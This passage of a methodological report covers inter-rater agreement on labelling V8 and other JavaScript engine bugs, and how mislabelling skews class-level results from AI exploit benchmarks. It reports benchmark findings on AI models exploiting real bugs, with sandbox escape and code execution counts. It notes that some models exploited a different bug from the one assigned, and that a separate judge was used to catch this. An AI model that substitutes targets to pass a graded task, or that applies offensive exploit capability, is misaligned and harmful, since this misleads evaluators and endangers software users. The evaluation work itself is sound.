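Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if each kept the same overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. The labeller using patches chooses "modelling" for 22 of the 40 bugs (0.55), and the labeller using exploits does so for 14 (0.35). At random, both would choose "modelling" for 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.1925 of the bugs and "bounds" for 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.2925, so chance agreement is 0.1925 + 0.2925 = 0.485.

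Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.70 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. By a common convention, 0.42 counts as "moderate" agreement. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 40 bugs, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.69.

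Kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. In ten of the twelve, the patch label is "modelling" and the exploit label is "bounds". If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The likelier explanation is that patches and exploits reveal different steps of the same failure. Evaluators should publish the full table along with kappa so that readers can see such patterns.

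Kappa can also be very low when nearly all the bugs belong to one class. Suppose that two labellers each call 38 of 40 bugs "bounds" and two "modelling", but choose different bugs for "modelling". They agree on 36 bugs, or 90%. Their chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. The low value is reasonable here because the labellers never agreed on a modelling error, which the 90% agreement doesn't show. An evaluator who wanted a stratum of modelling errors couldn't rely on either labeller's list.

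### Comparing sets of labels

In the invented example, kappa counts "modelling" and "bounds" as a complete disagreement, even though both labels may fit the same bug. One solution is to ask each labeller for a list of every class that applies and measure how much the lists overlap.

Krippendorff's alpha is suitable for this. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average distance between the labels given to the same bug, and Dₑ is the average distance to expect if someone shuffled all the labels among the bugs. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Alpha also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels, which makes it useful for engine bugs because many of them lack an analysis or a CWE number.

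Using alpha with sets requires a rule for the distance between two sets. A common choice is MASI ("measuring agreement on set-valued items"), which defines the distance as 1 − J × M. J is the number of classes the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a class the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing.

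| First labeller | Second labeller | J | M | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Modelling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Modelling, bounds | Bounds | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Modelling, bounds | Bounds, type confusion | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| Modelling | Bounds | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the single labels in the example of 40 bugs, alpha is 0.40, close to kappa. Now suppose that the person using patches traces the ten disputed modelling errors further, finds that each leads to a lost bounds check, and lists both classes. The person using exploits still lists only "bounds". The distance for each of these ten bugs falls from 1 to 2/3. The other two disagreements keep a distance of 1, so the average distance is

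Dₒ = (10 × 2/3 + 2 × 1) / 40 ≈ 0.217

Shuffling the labels would give an expected distance of about 0.510, so alpha rises to about 0.57. The facts about the bugs haven't changed, but the labellers can now record more of what they know.

The result depends on the distance rule. If the evaluators used 1 − J as the distance and left out M, alpha would be 0.63. They should therefore choose the rule before seeing the labels and name it when they report the result.

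MASI treats all classes as equally different, which suits a short list but not the CWE catalogue, where some entries are narrower versions of others. CWE-CVE Benchmark's *A Hierarchical Scoring System for Evaluating Automated CVE-to-CWE Assignments* describes a method that gives partial credit for choosing a closely related entry. The method expands each set of chosen entries to include all the broader entries above them, then compares the expanded sets.

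For example, suppose the correct entry has a parent and a grandparent in the catalogue, and a labeller chooses the parent. The enlarged correct set has three entries, and the labeller's has two, both of which are also in the correct set. Precision, the share of the labeller's entries that are correct, is 2/2. Recall, the share of correct entries that the labeller included, is 2/3. Their harmonic mean, the usual combined score, is 0.8, whereas an exact comparison would have given the labeller zero.

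This method helps when labels differ in how specific they are, such as CWE-119 and CWE-787, but not when they name different steps in the same bug. For example, CWE-733, for compilers that remove security-critical code, can lead to CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. The method would give that pair no credit, as if the labels were unrelated, because they are in different branches of the catalogue.

Two people can appear to disagree about a bug just because one labeled the root cause and the other labeled the memory error it led to. Recording the two in separate fields mostly avoids this problem and lets evaluators calculate kappa for each field.

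### Three researchers with the same evidence

The best measurement of agreement on engine bugs comes from Ma and colleagues' study of 241 vulnerabilities. Three security researchers, each with three to five years of experience, labelled the first half of the vulnerabilities independently. They discussed their differences, and a senior colleague with more than ten years of experience decided the cases they couldn't settle. The three researchers then labelled the second half. Kappa was 0.51 in the first round and 0.85 after the discussion and the second round.

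We can roughly convert kappa into a share of bugs if we assume that the figures refer to the study's six main causes, and that each researcher used those causes in the proportions the study finally reported. Two researchers would then agree by chance on about 24% of the bugs. A kappa of 0.51 would correspond to agreement on about 63% of the bugs. The kappa of 0.85, after the discussion, would correspond to about 89%, so two researchers would still give different causes for roughly one bug in nine.

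The first-round result is more worrying for evaluators. The three researchers were specialists working on the same bugs, and the team had collected patches and developers' discussions for those bugs, so unlike in the invented example, their disagreements can't come mainly from reading different sources. Two people who label bugs using different sources would probably agree even less.

However, the low first-round figure may partly reflect an unfinished taxonomy. The team used open coding, in which researchers develop the categories as they read the material. Some early disagreements may have been about what the categories should be, and people who start with the finished list might score above 0.51.

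The figure may have risen to 0.85 because the discussion produced clearer definitions that other people could also use. The researchers may instead have learned one another's habits, in which case a new labeller with the same written definitions would agree with them less. It is also unclear whether 0.85 covers only the second half or includes labels from the first half that the team had already reconciled, which would raise the figure without showing that the researchers could agree independently.

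The team could distinguish between these explanations by having someone who missed the discussion label the same bugs using the finished definitions. If that person's labels matched the team's with a kappa near 0.85, the definitions would account for most of the agreement.

Ma and colleagues had three labellers but used Cohen's kappa, which compares only two, and they don't explain how they reached a single figure. Researchers often average the values for the three pairs, but an average of 0.51 could mean that every pair agreed moderately, or that two people agreed well (0.75) and the third agreed much less with both (0.39 each). In the second case, the evaluator should find out what the third person did differently. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle three labellers, but the pairwise values would still be worth publishing.

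The study also reports only one kappa per round, although its researchers labelled both symptoms and root causes. Symptoms are probably easier to agree on, since there are six categories instead of 15 and a crash is often direct evidence of the symptom. If so, agreement on root causes was lower than the reported figures, and an evaluator who stratifies bugs by cause needs the kappa for root causes alone.

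High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right. Three people who read the same misleading patch may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would raise kappa.

### Errors in CWE assignments

Evidence about CWE labels covers far more vulnerabilities but very few engine bugs. NVD compares its own CWE choices with those of the organisations that issue CVE records. For one part of CISA, NVD's *CWE Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) U.S. Civilian Government* (2025) lists 19 matches among 22 records, or 86.4%. That rate falls in the middle of NVD's three bands (70% to 94.9%).

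The figure counts some differing labels as matches. For CVE-2024-45744, CISA chose CWE-257 (storing passwords in a recoverable form) and CWE-312 (storing sensitive information unencrypted). NVD chose CWE-522, a broader entry for poorly protected credentials, but still counted both of CISA's entries as matches. When NVD rejected an entry, its stated reason was that a more specific one was available. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether labels are specific enough.

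Applying the 86.4% figure to browser bugs would also be risky, because many of the 22 records involve familiar weaknesses in other kinds of software, such as missing authentication or database commands that an attacker can alter. These weaknesses give labellers fewer steps to choose from than a compiler bug does.

In *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, Şimşek, Xia and colleagues examined all of NVD, which had more than 280,000 records in December 2024. They found that 55% of the records had an invalid CWE entry or none. Invalid entries include those that MITRE prohibits for labelling vulnerabilities, those that it discourages because they are too general, and two placeholders that NVD uses when it has no suitable class. More than a quarter of all records have one of these placeholders.

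The 55% differs from an ordinary error rate. MITRE introduced the prohibited and discouraged tags in 2019, so many of the older labels followed the rules of their time. The researchers also assumed that every label with a permitted entry was correct, because they had no better standard for such a large database. CWE-787 therefore counts as a valid label for CVE-2021-30632, although it omits the cause.

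NVD's procedure may make this problem worse. Şimşek and colleagues explain that its analysts choose from a simplified list of 130 entries instead of the full catalogue of more than 940. When no entry fits, they use a placeholder. The short list is more likely to omit an unusual cause, such as a compiler's wrong record of side effects, than a common memory error.

Later corrections seldom solve the problem. Şimşek and colleagues found that NVD had corrected only a few of the invalid labels, and that many changes moved a record just one or two steps within the same branch of the catalogue. Such a change might replace a general memory-error label with a more specific one, but it usually wouldn't replace it with a label for the error's cause.

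The people who know a product best don't always check its labels either. MITRE sometimes asks the organisations that issued the records to review proposed CWE changes. CWE-CVE Benchmark reports that in one such exercise, MITRE received feedback on only 27% of the records it had sent out. The rest kept their existing labels, which may be correct, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the developers have confirmed them.

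### Automated labelling

Researchers have tried to automate classification because there are hundreds of thousands of records. Şimşek and colleagues built FixV2W, a tool to repair invalid CWE labels. It learns from a network of links between vulnerabilities, CWE entries and affected products, without using bug descriptions, then ranks the CWE entries most likely to apply to a given vulnerability.

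The team trained FixV2W on a copy of NVD from August 2021 and tested it on labels that NVD had corrected by December 2024. For records that had started with a prohibited entry, the tool's first ten suggestions included the correct entry in 65% of cases and an entry from the correct branch in 93%. When the correct entry appeared, it was usually first or second.

These results are useful to someone who can review a short list of suggestions, but they don't mean that the tool is right 65% of the time when it gives a single answer. The tool also seems poorly suited to engine bugs. Most V8 bugs affect the same product, Chrome, so product links can't distinguish a range-analysis error from a forgotten bounds check. To tell them apart, a labeller needs to know what the patch changed.

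Other systems use the text of the CVE record. Şimşek and colleagues report that one of them, ThreatZoom, reached 92% accuracy on NVD data when choosing only a broad class, and 75% on MITRE's data. High accuracy may be easy to achieve for browser bugs. If the description says "Out of bounds write in V8" and the expected answer is CWE-787, a program can succeed by matching the words, so its accuracy would not show whether it could identify the cause.

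There is little evidence on how well language models label vulnerabilities. Şimşek and colleagues mention CWE GPT, an unpublished tool based on ChatGPT that supplies the model with CWE's definitions to reduce invented answers. Early results looked promising, but the tool still gave some invented answers. This result comes from one early system, so it is weak evidence about current models. There seems to be no published measurement of how accurately language models label the root causes of JavaScript engine bugs.

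An evaluator who wants to use a model as a labeller can measure how often it agrees with people. The evaluator should give the model and the human labellers the same patches and definitions, and remove the CVE number and any published class, because the model may otherwise repeat a label it has seen. Comparing the labels separately for root causes and memory errors would show whether the model can trace a failure to its cause or only recognise the resulting error.

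Two models may have learned from the same advisories and analyses, and so may agree on the same wrong class. A second model therefore doesn't count as an independent labeller. Running one model twice measures only how consistent that model is. People who have traced the bugs need to check at least some of the labels.

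## What disagreement does to results reported by class

When a labeller moves a bug from one class to another, an AI system's scores for both classes change even though its answers stay the same. The size of the change depends on which bugs move, so knowing how many labels are wrong is not enough to correct the results.

### How wrong labels change the gap between two classes

Take an invented challenge set of 40 bugs. Twenty are side-effect modelling errors ("modelling"), and the other twenty are bounds checks that a programmer forgot ("bounds"). A system solves 4 of the modelling bugs (20%) and 12 of the bounds bugs (60%), a gap of 40 percentage points. The evaluator wants the classes to name root causes, but the labeller calls eight of the modelling bugs "bounds" because they end in an out-of-bounds access. There are now 12 bugs labelled "modelling" and 28 labelled "bounds", and the gap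 depends on how many of the eight the system had solved:

| Solved bugs among the eight | "Modelling" score | "Bounds" score | Gap | Chance, if the eight are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 12 of 28 (43%) | 10 points | 10% |
| 1 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 21 points | 36% |
| 2 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 33 points | 38% |
| 3 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 45 points | 14% |
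| 4 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 57 points | 1% |

If the labeller picks the eight bugs at random, the expected gap shrinks from 40 points to about 29 (40 × 20/28), because only 20 of the 28 bugs now in the "bounds" stratum belong there. The other eight are modelling bugs, which the system seldom solves.

Labellers can also make mistakes in both directions. If the mistakes have nothing to do with which bugs the system solves, then

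expected gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

where p and q are the shares of each stratum that have the right label. In the earlier invented comparison of patch and exploit labels, the exploit labels put 14 bugs under "modelling" and 26 under "bounds". If the patch labels were all correct, 12 of the 14 and 16 of the 26 would be in the right stratum, so p + q − 1 ≈ 0.47. A true gap of 40 points would appear as about 19.

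Random mistakes therefore tend to hide differences between classes, but mistakes are unlikely to be random when labels come from published exploits. If the labeller uses an exploit where one exists and the patch otherwise, modelling bugs with published exploits will usually be labelled "bounds", because an exploit usually demonstrates the out-of-bounds access. Those without exploits keep the correct label. The bugs with exploits are probably also easier for an AI system, because somebody has already shown that they are exploitable and the system may have seen the exploit, or an article about it, during training. The solved modelling bugs would then be concentrated among the mislabelled ones. In the extreme case, all four solved modelling bugs are labelled "bounds", so the gap grows to 57 points and the system appears to have solved no modelling bugs.

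A different label source could have the opposite effect. If the labeller relies on root-cause analyses and falls back on the CVE record when there is none, well-documented modelling errors are labelled correctly and obscure ones are labelled "bounds". A system that solves only the well-documented errors would then show a gap of 10 points.

Adding more bugs does not remove this kind of error. With 20 correctly labelled bugs in each class, the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gap runs from about 12 to 68 points. A set ten times as large would have a much narrower interval, but if its labels followed the same pattern, the interval would be centred on 57 or 10 points instead of 40.

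### The claim about class in ExploitBench

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine AI models on 41 known V8 bugs and drew conclusions about which classes of bug the models could exploit. For each bug, they gave the model V8's source code, the patch that fixed the bug and a short description of the bug. The model had three attempts at each bug and 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8's sandbox stayed on throughout.

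An automatic grader checked for 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers, and credited a model with anything it achieved in any of the three attempts. These are the numbers of bugs on which each model reached each tier. The last column counts only the highest capability, running code of the attacker's choice:

| Model | Ran the patched code | Triggered the bug | Gained a foothold inside the sandbox | Gained access beyond the sandbox | Achieved code execution |
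|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and Brumley say that class predicts how far the eight publicly available models get. Several of those models gained a foothold on type confusions in WebAssembly, a compact code format that V8 runs alongside JavaScript, but none did on JIT-compiler bugs. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, they say class "largely disappears as a predictor".

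Their explanation for the difference is plausible. The relevant WebAssembly code is fairly self-contained, so a model that has the patch can follow a bug from beginning to end. With a JIT bug, the model has to reason about several compiler phases and about when the engine compiles a function.

The grader may also contribute to the difference. A model gets credit for triggering a bug only if the vulnerable version crashes, stops differently from the fixed version, or produces an AddressSanitizer error. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that JIT bugs rarely do any of these things, because the compiler's mistake is to produce wrong code. A test like Groß's for CVE-2019-17026, which only returns a wrong number, would get no credit for triggering the bug even though it demonstrates the mistake. A low triggering score on JIT bugs therefore doesn't show that a model failed to understand or reach the faulty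 behaviour. The foothold tier has its own checks, so this problem doesn't explain the results there.

A bug's class can predict differences only where results vary. Nearly every model ran the patched code on nearly every bug, and no public model achieved code execution in the main test, so the claim about public models depends on results in the middle tiers.

### What the classes contain

The evidence for the claim includes a graph of how many capabilities the models gained over time. The results are grouped "by bug class" according to its title, but by V8 subsystem according to its caption. The groups are WebAssembly, JIT, JavaScript and "Other", which are mostly names of components. They do not distinguish a side-effect modelling error from a range-analysis error, or an out-of-bounds access from a type confusion.

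| Group in the graph | Runs | Share of runs | Fewest bugs it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | 359 | 36% | 14 |
| JIT | 226 | 22% | 9 |
| JavaScript | 102 | 10% | 4 |
| Other | 321 | 32% | 12 |
| Total | 1,008 | 100% | 39 |

The minimum bug counts in the last column follow from the study's design. Nine models had three attempts at each bug, so each bug accounts for at most 27 runs, and the 359 WebAssembly runs must come from at least 14 bugs. The minimums add up to 39 of the 41 bugs, so no group can have more than two bugs above its minimum. "Other" has at least 12 bugs, more than the JIT group is likely to have.

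The graph also includes only 1,008 runs, 99 fewer than the 1,107 expected from 41 bugs with 27 runs each. Another table in the paper counts 1,007 runs that reached the patched code, so the graph may leave out the runs that didn't. If so, it omits the least successful runs, and its averages are too high. The effect on the comparison between groups would depend on which groups those runs came from.

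When Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview's 18 successes, they use different groups:

| Group in the text | Successes | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly type confusion | 6 | A component and a memory error |
| JIT-compiler family | 3 | Components and a language feature |
| Historical baseline cohort | 9 | Apparently, how the bugs entered the benchmark |

Half of the successes are in the historical cohort, which isn't a class of bug because a historical bug could be anywhere in the engine, including a compiler or WebAssembly. The paper doesn't define the cohort. It states that all 41 bugs were reported in 2024 or later, but the benchmark includes CVE-2023-6702, whose number dates from 2023.

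The JIT family is also doubtful. Its three bugs are labeled Maglev, Ignition and explicit resource management. Maglev is one of V8's JIT compilers, but Ignition is its interpreter, and explicit resource management is a JavaScript feature for releasing things such as open files when a block of code ends. The last two bugs could still involve a compiler, but only the first can be identified as a JIT bug from its label alone.

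The main claim also compares categories that are defined differently. "WebAssembly type confusion" names a component and a memory error, while "JIT-compiler bug" names only a component and can include type confusions. One of the 41 bugs, CVE-2025-2135, is a type confusion that Sakura traced to a failure to handle aliasing. A labeller who sorts by memory error would put it with the WebAssembly type confusions, while one who sorts by cause would put it with errors in the compiler's analysis. The comparison therefore can't show whether public models did better because the bugs were in WebAssembly or because they were type confusions. Comparing type confusions in WebAssembly with those in the JIT compilers would separate the two explanations.

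### Which conclusions survive relabelling

In the standard setup, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs and the public models on none, so the difference between them doesn't depend on how the bugs are classified. (GPT-5.5 achieved it on one bug when run with OpenAI's own command-line tool instead.) Accounts differ on who ran the test. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in Anthropic's own post about the results, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that the company ran all the Claude models and the benchmark's authors verified the results.

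The finding that WebAssembly bugs were easier than JIT bugs for the public models probably holds as a comparison of components, because labellers should seldom disagree about which component a bug is in. The main risk is the large "Other" group. If several of its bugs turned out to involve a JIT compiler, the JIT group could double in size and its average could rise or fall.

The stronger claim that public models gained no foothold on JIT bugs could become false if a single bug were reclassified. In a second version of the test, the software prompted models to keep going when they stopped early, and GPT-5.5 gained a foothold on 22 of the 41 bugs. Going by the minimums for the other groups, at most 16 of the 41 are in WebAssembly, so at least six of the 22 were elsewhere. If any of those has its root cause in a JIT compiler, the claim is false for that version of the test.

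The published totals don't show that class stops mattering for Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley give the number of successes in each group but not the total number of bugs, so readers can't calculate success rates from the text. The run counts suggest about 15 WebAssembly bugs and 9 JIT bugs. If all nine historical successes were in WebAssembly and only the Maglev bug belonged to the JIT group, the model would have succeeded on 15 of 15 WebAssembly bugs and 1 of 9 JIT bugs. If the JIT group instead included all three members of the JIT family and six of the historical successes, and the other three historical successes belonged to neither group, the model would have succeeded on 6 of 15 WebAssembly bugs and 9 of 9 JIT bugs. Both extremes are unlikely, but they allow opposite conclusions about which component is harder.

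With the historical cohort left out, there are too few bugs to tell whether success depends on class. Mythos Preview succeeded on six of 15 WebAssembly bugs (40%) and three of nine JIT bugs (33%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 33 points in favour of JIT bugs to 46 points in favour of WebAssembly, so a large effect of class could easily go unnoticed. It is safe to conclude only that Mythos Preview succeeded in more than one part of V8, including WebAssembly and at least one JIT compiler.

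The set of successes also varies between tests. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs in the main test and 16 in the version with prompts. Cheng and colleagues report 21 distinct bugs when they combine the two. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded on 13 bugs in both versions, five only in the main test and three only with prompts. A class with three successes in one version might have one or five in the other, even if every label were correct.

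Other researchers could regroup some of the results. Lee and Brumley have released their code and the public models' transcripts, and ExploitBench has a public dataset on Hugging Face. They don't offer transcripts for Mythos Preview, but a later study that used the same benchmark lists the bugs on which the model succeeded.

### Dividing the bugs by difficulty

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) divided the 41 bugs into 21 easier and 20 harder ones by whether Mythos Preview had achieved code execution on them in either version of the test. Labellers can't disagree about this division, because anyone with the original results would make the same one.

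The researchers tested what happens when models continue past the point where they would normally stop. They gave two newer models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a limit of 2,000 turns. Without encouragement, both usually stopped early. When the software prompted DeepSeek to continue and periodically summarised its work, its average rose by 2.44 capabilities on the easier bugs and 1.20 on the harder ones.

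These groups show where extra effort helps, but they don't explain why a bug is hard. A bug may be in the harder group because its cause is obscure, because it offers little control over memory or because Mythos Preview was unlucky in six attempts. CVE-2025-2135, an error in compiler analysis, is in the harder group, but that alone doesn't show that such errors are generally hard. Using the groups to test Mythos Preview would also be circular, because its own results define them.

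The study raises another possible explanation for differences between classes, which is that the models' summaries sometimes declared a capability impossible. DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of such cases, compared with 21.8% in comparable runs without that judgement. The models might have made this judgement more often when they were already stuck. But some of the judgements were premature, because the models later achieved what they had called impossible.

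A model might stop trying sooner on bugs that produce no visible crash, and JIT bugs often produce none. Part of the gap between WebAssembly and JIT bugs would then come from differences in persistence. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, but their results show that persistence can have a large effect. Their method restarts a model from a summary when it keeps stopping, and instructs it to record claims of impossibility as unproven. On the 21 easier bugs, MiMo achieved 67.0% of the possible capabilities with this method and 32.4% when it could stop as usual.

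With the same method, MiMo achieved code execution on five of the 21 bugs and DeepSeek on two. The sharp division between Mythos Preview and public models in the May 2026 results therefore no longer holds. Any claim about which classes public models can't exploit should state the date, the turn limit and the software around the model.

### When one bug counts many times

The shaded bands in the graph by subsystem show the standard error of each average, which indicates how much it might vary by chance. Lee and Brumley calculated it across runs, treating the 359 WebAssembly runs as independent, but those runs cover only about 15 bugs. If one bug is unusually easy, all of its runs will tend to score well.

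A standard correction estimates how many independent runs would carry the same information:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per bug, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same bug. With 359 runs, about 24 per bug and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the result is 359/7.9, or about 45. The correct standard error would be nearly three times the one in the graph. The real correlation could be higher or lower but is unlikely to be zero, since some bugs are much easier than others.

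A test that starts from crashes can have this problem in a less obvious form. In its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test on Firefox 147 with five trials for each of 50 crash categories, and reports results with and without the two most exploited bugs.

Fifty categories with five trials each make 250 trials, but the trials within a category share a starting point, and the categories may share bugs. Park and colleagues' crash records showed that one bug can easily produce several crashes. The same bug might appear as an invalid read in one category and an invalid write in another. An evaluator who treated those categories as different classes would count successes against that bug in both.

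To see why Anthropic's second set of figures matters, suppose that a model succeeds in 150 of the 250 trials, or 60%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 54% to 66%. If all five trials in a category always had the same outcome, there would be only 50 independent results, and the interval would widen to 46% to 74%. If 140 of the 150 successes used the same two bugs, the model would be very good at exploiting those two but would have only ten successes with any others. If both bugs were range-analysis errors, reporting by class would make the model look excellent at exploiting that whole class on the evidence of two bugs.

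Subtracting the 140 successes wouldn't give a fair score for the remaining bugs, because the model may have chosen the two easiest bugs and never tried the others. The evaluator would have to fix those two and run the test again. The original test measures how well the model finds the best route available, and the rerun measures how well it manages without that route. A report on how well a model exploits each class needs the rerun, because a model that is free to choose its bug also chooses its class.

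### Checking which bug a system used

A success can be counted in the wrong class even when every label is right, because the system may have exploited a bug other than the one it was given. An old version of V8 contains many bugs that developers fixed later. If a system is given a use-after-free but finds and exploits a range-analysis error instead, the success doesn't measure its ability to exploit use-after-frees.

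Wang and colleagues designed ExploitGym to detect this. Of its 898 tasks, 185 involve V8, 193 involve the Linux kernel and 520 involve other programs. For V8, the researchers began with 403 candidate bugs from Chromium's issue tracker and kept those they could reproduce. A system receives a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but by default doesn't see the patch. It has two hours to obtain a secret value that it can read only by running code without permission. The main test turns off the usual defences, including V8's sandbox.

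Obtaining the secret proves that the system exploited something. A second AI system then reads the complete record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. The attempt counts as a success only if it did.

| Model | Secrets obtained, all tasks | Successes, all tasks | Successes on V8 | V8 successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 (69%) | 38 | 17 |
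| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 (57%) | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 (83%) | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 (42%) | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 (67%) | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 (78%) | 3 | 0 |

Without the judge, GPT-5.5 would have received credit for 90 exploits that used some other bug. It would have trailed Mythos Preview by 16 instead of 37, and a report by class would have counted all 90 under the classes of bugs that those exploits didn't use. The published comparison of secrets and successes combines all three kinds of software, so the rate for V8 alone may differ.

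Wang and colleagues found two patterns in the records. Usually, the system found a more powerful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it abandoned the intended bug as impossible to exploit and searched for a new one. Both patterns could bias a comparison of classes, because switching helps more when the intended bug is hard to exploit. Hard classes would then be credited with the most successes that belong to other classes, and would look easier than they are.

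The judge seems accurate. Two of the researchers examined 59 attempts that had obtained the secret and excluded one that neither could decide. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on the other 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). In the other two, the Claude judge wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug.

That matters for Mythos Preview because only the Claude judge assessed its attempts and those of Claude Opus 4.6. For the other models, both judges assessed the attempts and a human settled disagreements. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits of unrelated bugs, about 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two mistakes, but a correction of that size would still leave Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5.

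The judge still needs a definition of "the same bug". The researchers asked whether an exploit reached and triggered the intended vulnerable code. The answer is clear when the system has moved to another part of the program. It is less clear when two flaws are close together, or when a single wrong record can lead to either type confusion or an out-of-bounds access, as in CVE-2019-17026. An exploit that used the out-of-bounds access would presumably count as using the intended bug even if the benchmark's label was "type confusion", because the judge doesn't check whether the exploit relied on the memory error in the label.

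ExploitGym reports results by type of software, a division that labellers can hardly dispute, but even these results are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, yet Mythos Preview's success rate was about 21% on both, and GPT-5.5's was slightly higher on V8 (15%) than on ordinary programs (14%). Mythos Preview succeeded on fewer V8 tasks (38, compared with 107 from ordinary programs) because there were far fewer of them. The counts of 6, 3 and 9 for Mythos Preview's successes in ExploitBench could be just as misleading, and readers don't have the totals they would need to calculate success rates.

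Systems also did better on V8 bugs that people had reported than on those from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing service. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report more serious bugs, with a clearer effect on security. The gap could produce an apparent difference between classes. Fuzzers rarely detect side-effect modelling errors, because these often cause no crash, so people probably report a larger share of them. A system might then score well on modelling errors because they came from human reports, even if it was not particularly good at handling them.

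Lee and Brumley don't use a judge and argue that their automatic checks make one unnecessary. For the triggering tier, the grader compares the vulnerable version of V8 with the fixed one, so an exploit of an unrelated bug should behave the same way in both and earn no credit. They describe the checks for footholds and code execution as running on the vulnerable version. They also say each grading request runs both versions, but not whether an exploit that works on both loses credit at these higher tiers. If it doesn't, some of the 18 successes could involve other bugs, though this should be less common than in ExploitGym because the models could see the patch. Running the 18 successful exploits on the fixed versions would show whether any of them exploit other bugs.

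## Building and reporting a set when labels conflict

An evaluator can decide in advance how to handle conflicting labels and then measure how much the conflicts affect the results, even though it's impossible to make every label source agree. Before anyone labels a bug, the evaluator decides what question the strata will be used to answer.

### Choosing the question and the bugs

An evaluator could ask whether a system exploits bugs caused by a compiler's wrong analysis less often than bugs caused by a check that a programmer forgot. That is more useful than asking which classes of bug the system can exploit, which is too vague because "class" could mean a cause, a component or a memory error. The comparison requires strata based on root causes, while a question about which bugs a sandbox can contain probably requires strata based on memory errors. The evaluator can test whether a question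 is ready by trying to write down two possible results that would lead to different answers.

The evaluator should then freeze the list of bugs and give it a version number. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of detecting grievances in written posts, does this with its sentences before scoring any of them. It then uses three strata for different purposes: a random draw, sentences that a dictionary of grievance words scores highly, and sentences with low scores. The study makes claims about the whole population only from the random draw or from a sample reweighted to match a stated population.

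An evaluator who picks ten engine bugs from each class can compare a system's success rates across classes, but the average over the whole set doesn't estimate how often the system would succeed on engine bugs in general.

The list of bugs should not change after the first test run unless a bug's test environment is broken. In that case, the evaluator should remove the bug for every system and report the removal.

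### Recording four fields for each bug

Each bug needs separate fields for its root cause, lost check, memory error and component. Each entry also needs a source and a level of confidence, so that someone who doubts a label can check it. Here is a possible record for CVE-2019-17026, the SpiderMonkey bug with two possible memory errors:

| Field | Entry | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Side-effect modelling error | Patch and Groß's analysis | High |
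| Lost check | Bounds check | Van Amerongen's analysis | High |
| Lost check | Type check | Inferred from the advisory | Medium |
| Memory error | Out-of-bounds access | Van Amerongen's analysis | High |
| Memory error | Type confusion | Mozilla's advisory | Medium |
| Component | Optimising compiler | Patch | High |

Here, "high" means the patch or a detailed analysis shows the step directly. "Medium" means the entry relies on a short statement or an inference, and "low" would mean the labeller had only a class name copied from a database. The record should also include the engine version, the build and the date the labeller read each source, because all three can affect the label.

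Labellers can fill in fields out of habit. If every "out-of-bounds access" in the set has "bounds check" as its lost check and "range-analysis error" as its cause, a labeller has probably inferred the cause from the memory error instead of tracing it. High confidence in every field is also suspicious, because public evidence about engine bugs is uneven.

### Fixing the primary label before the test

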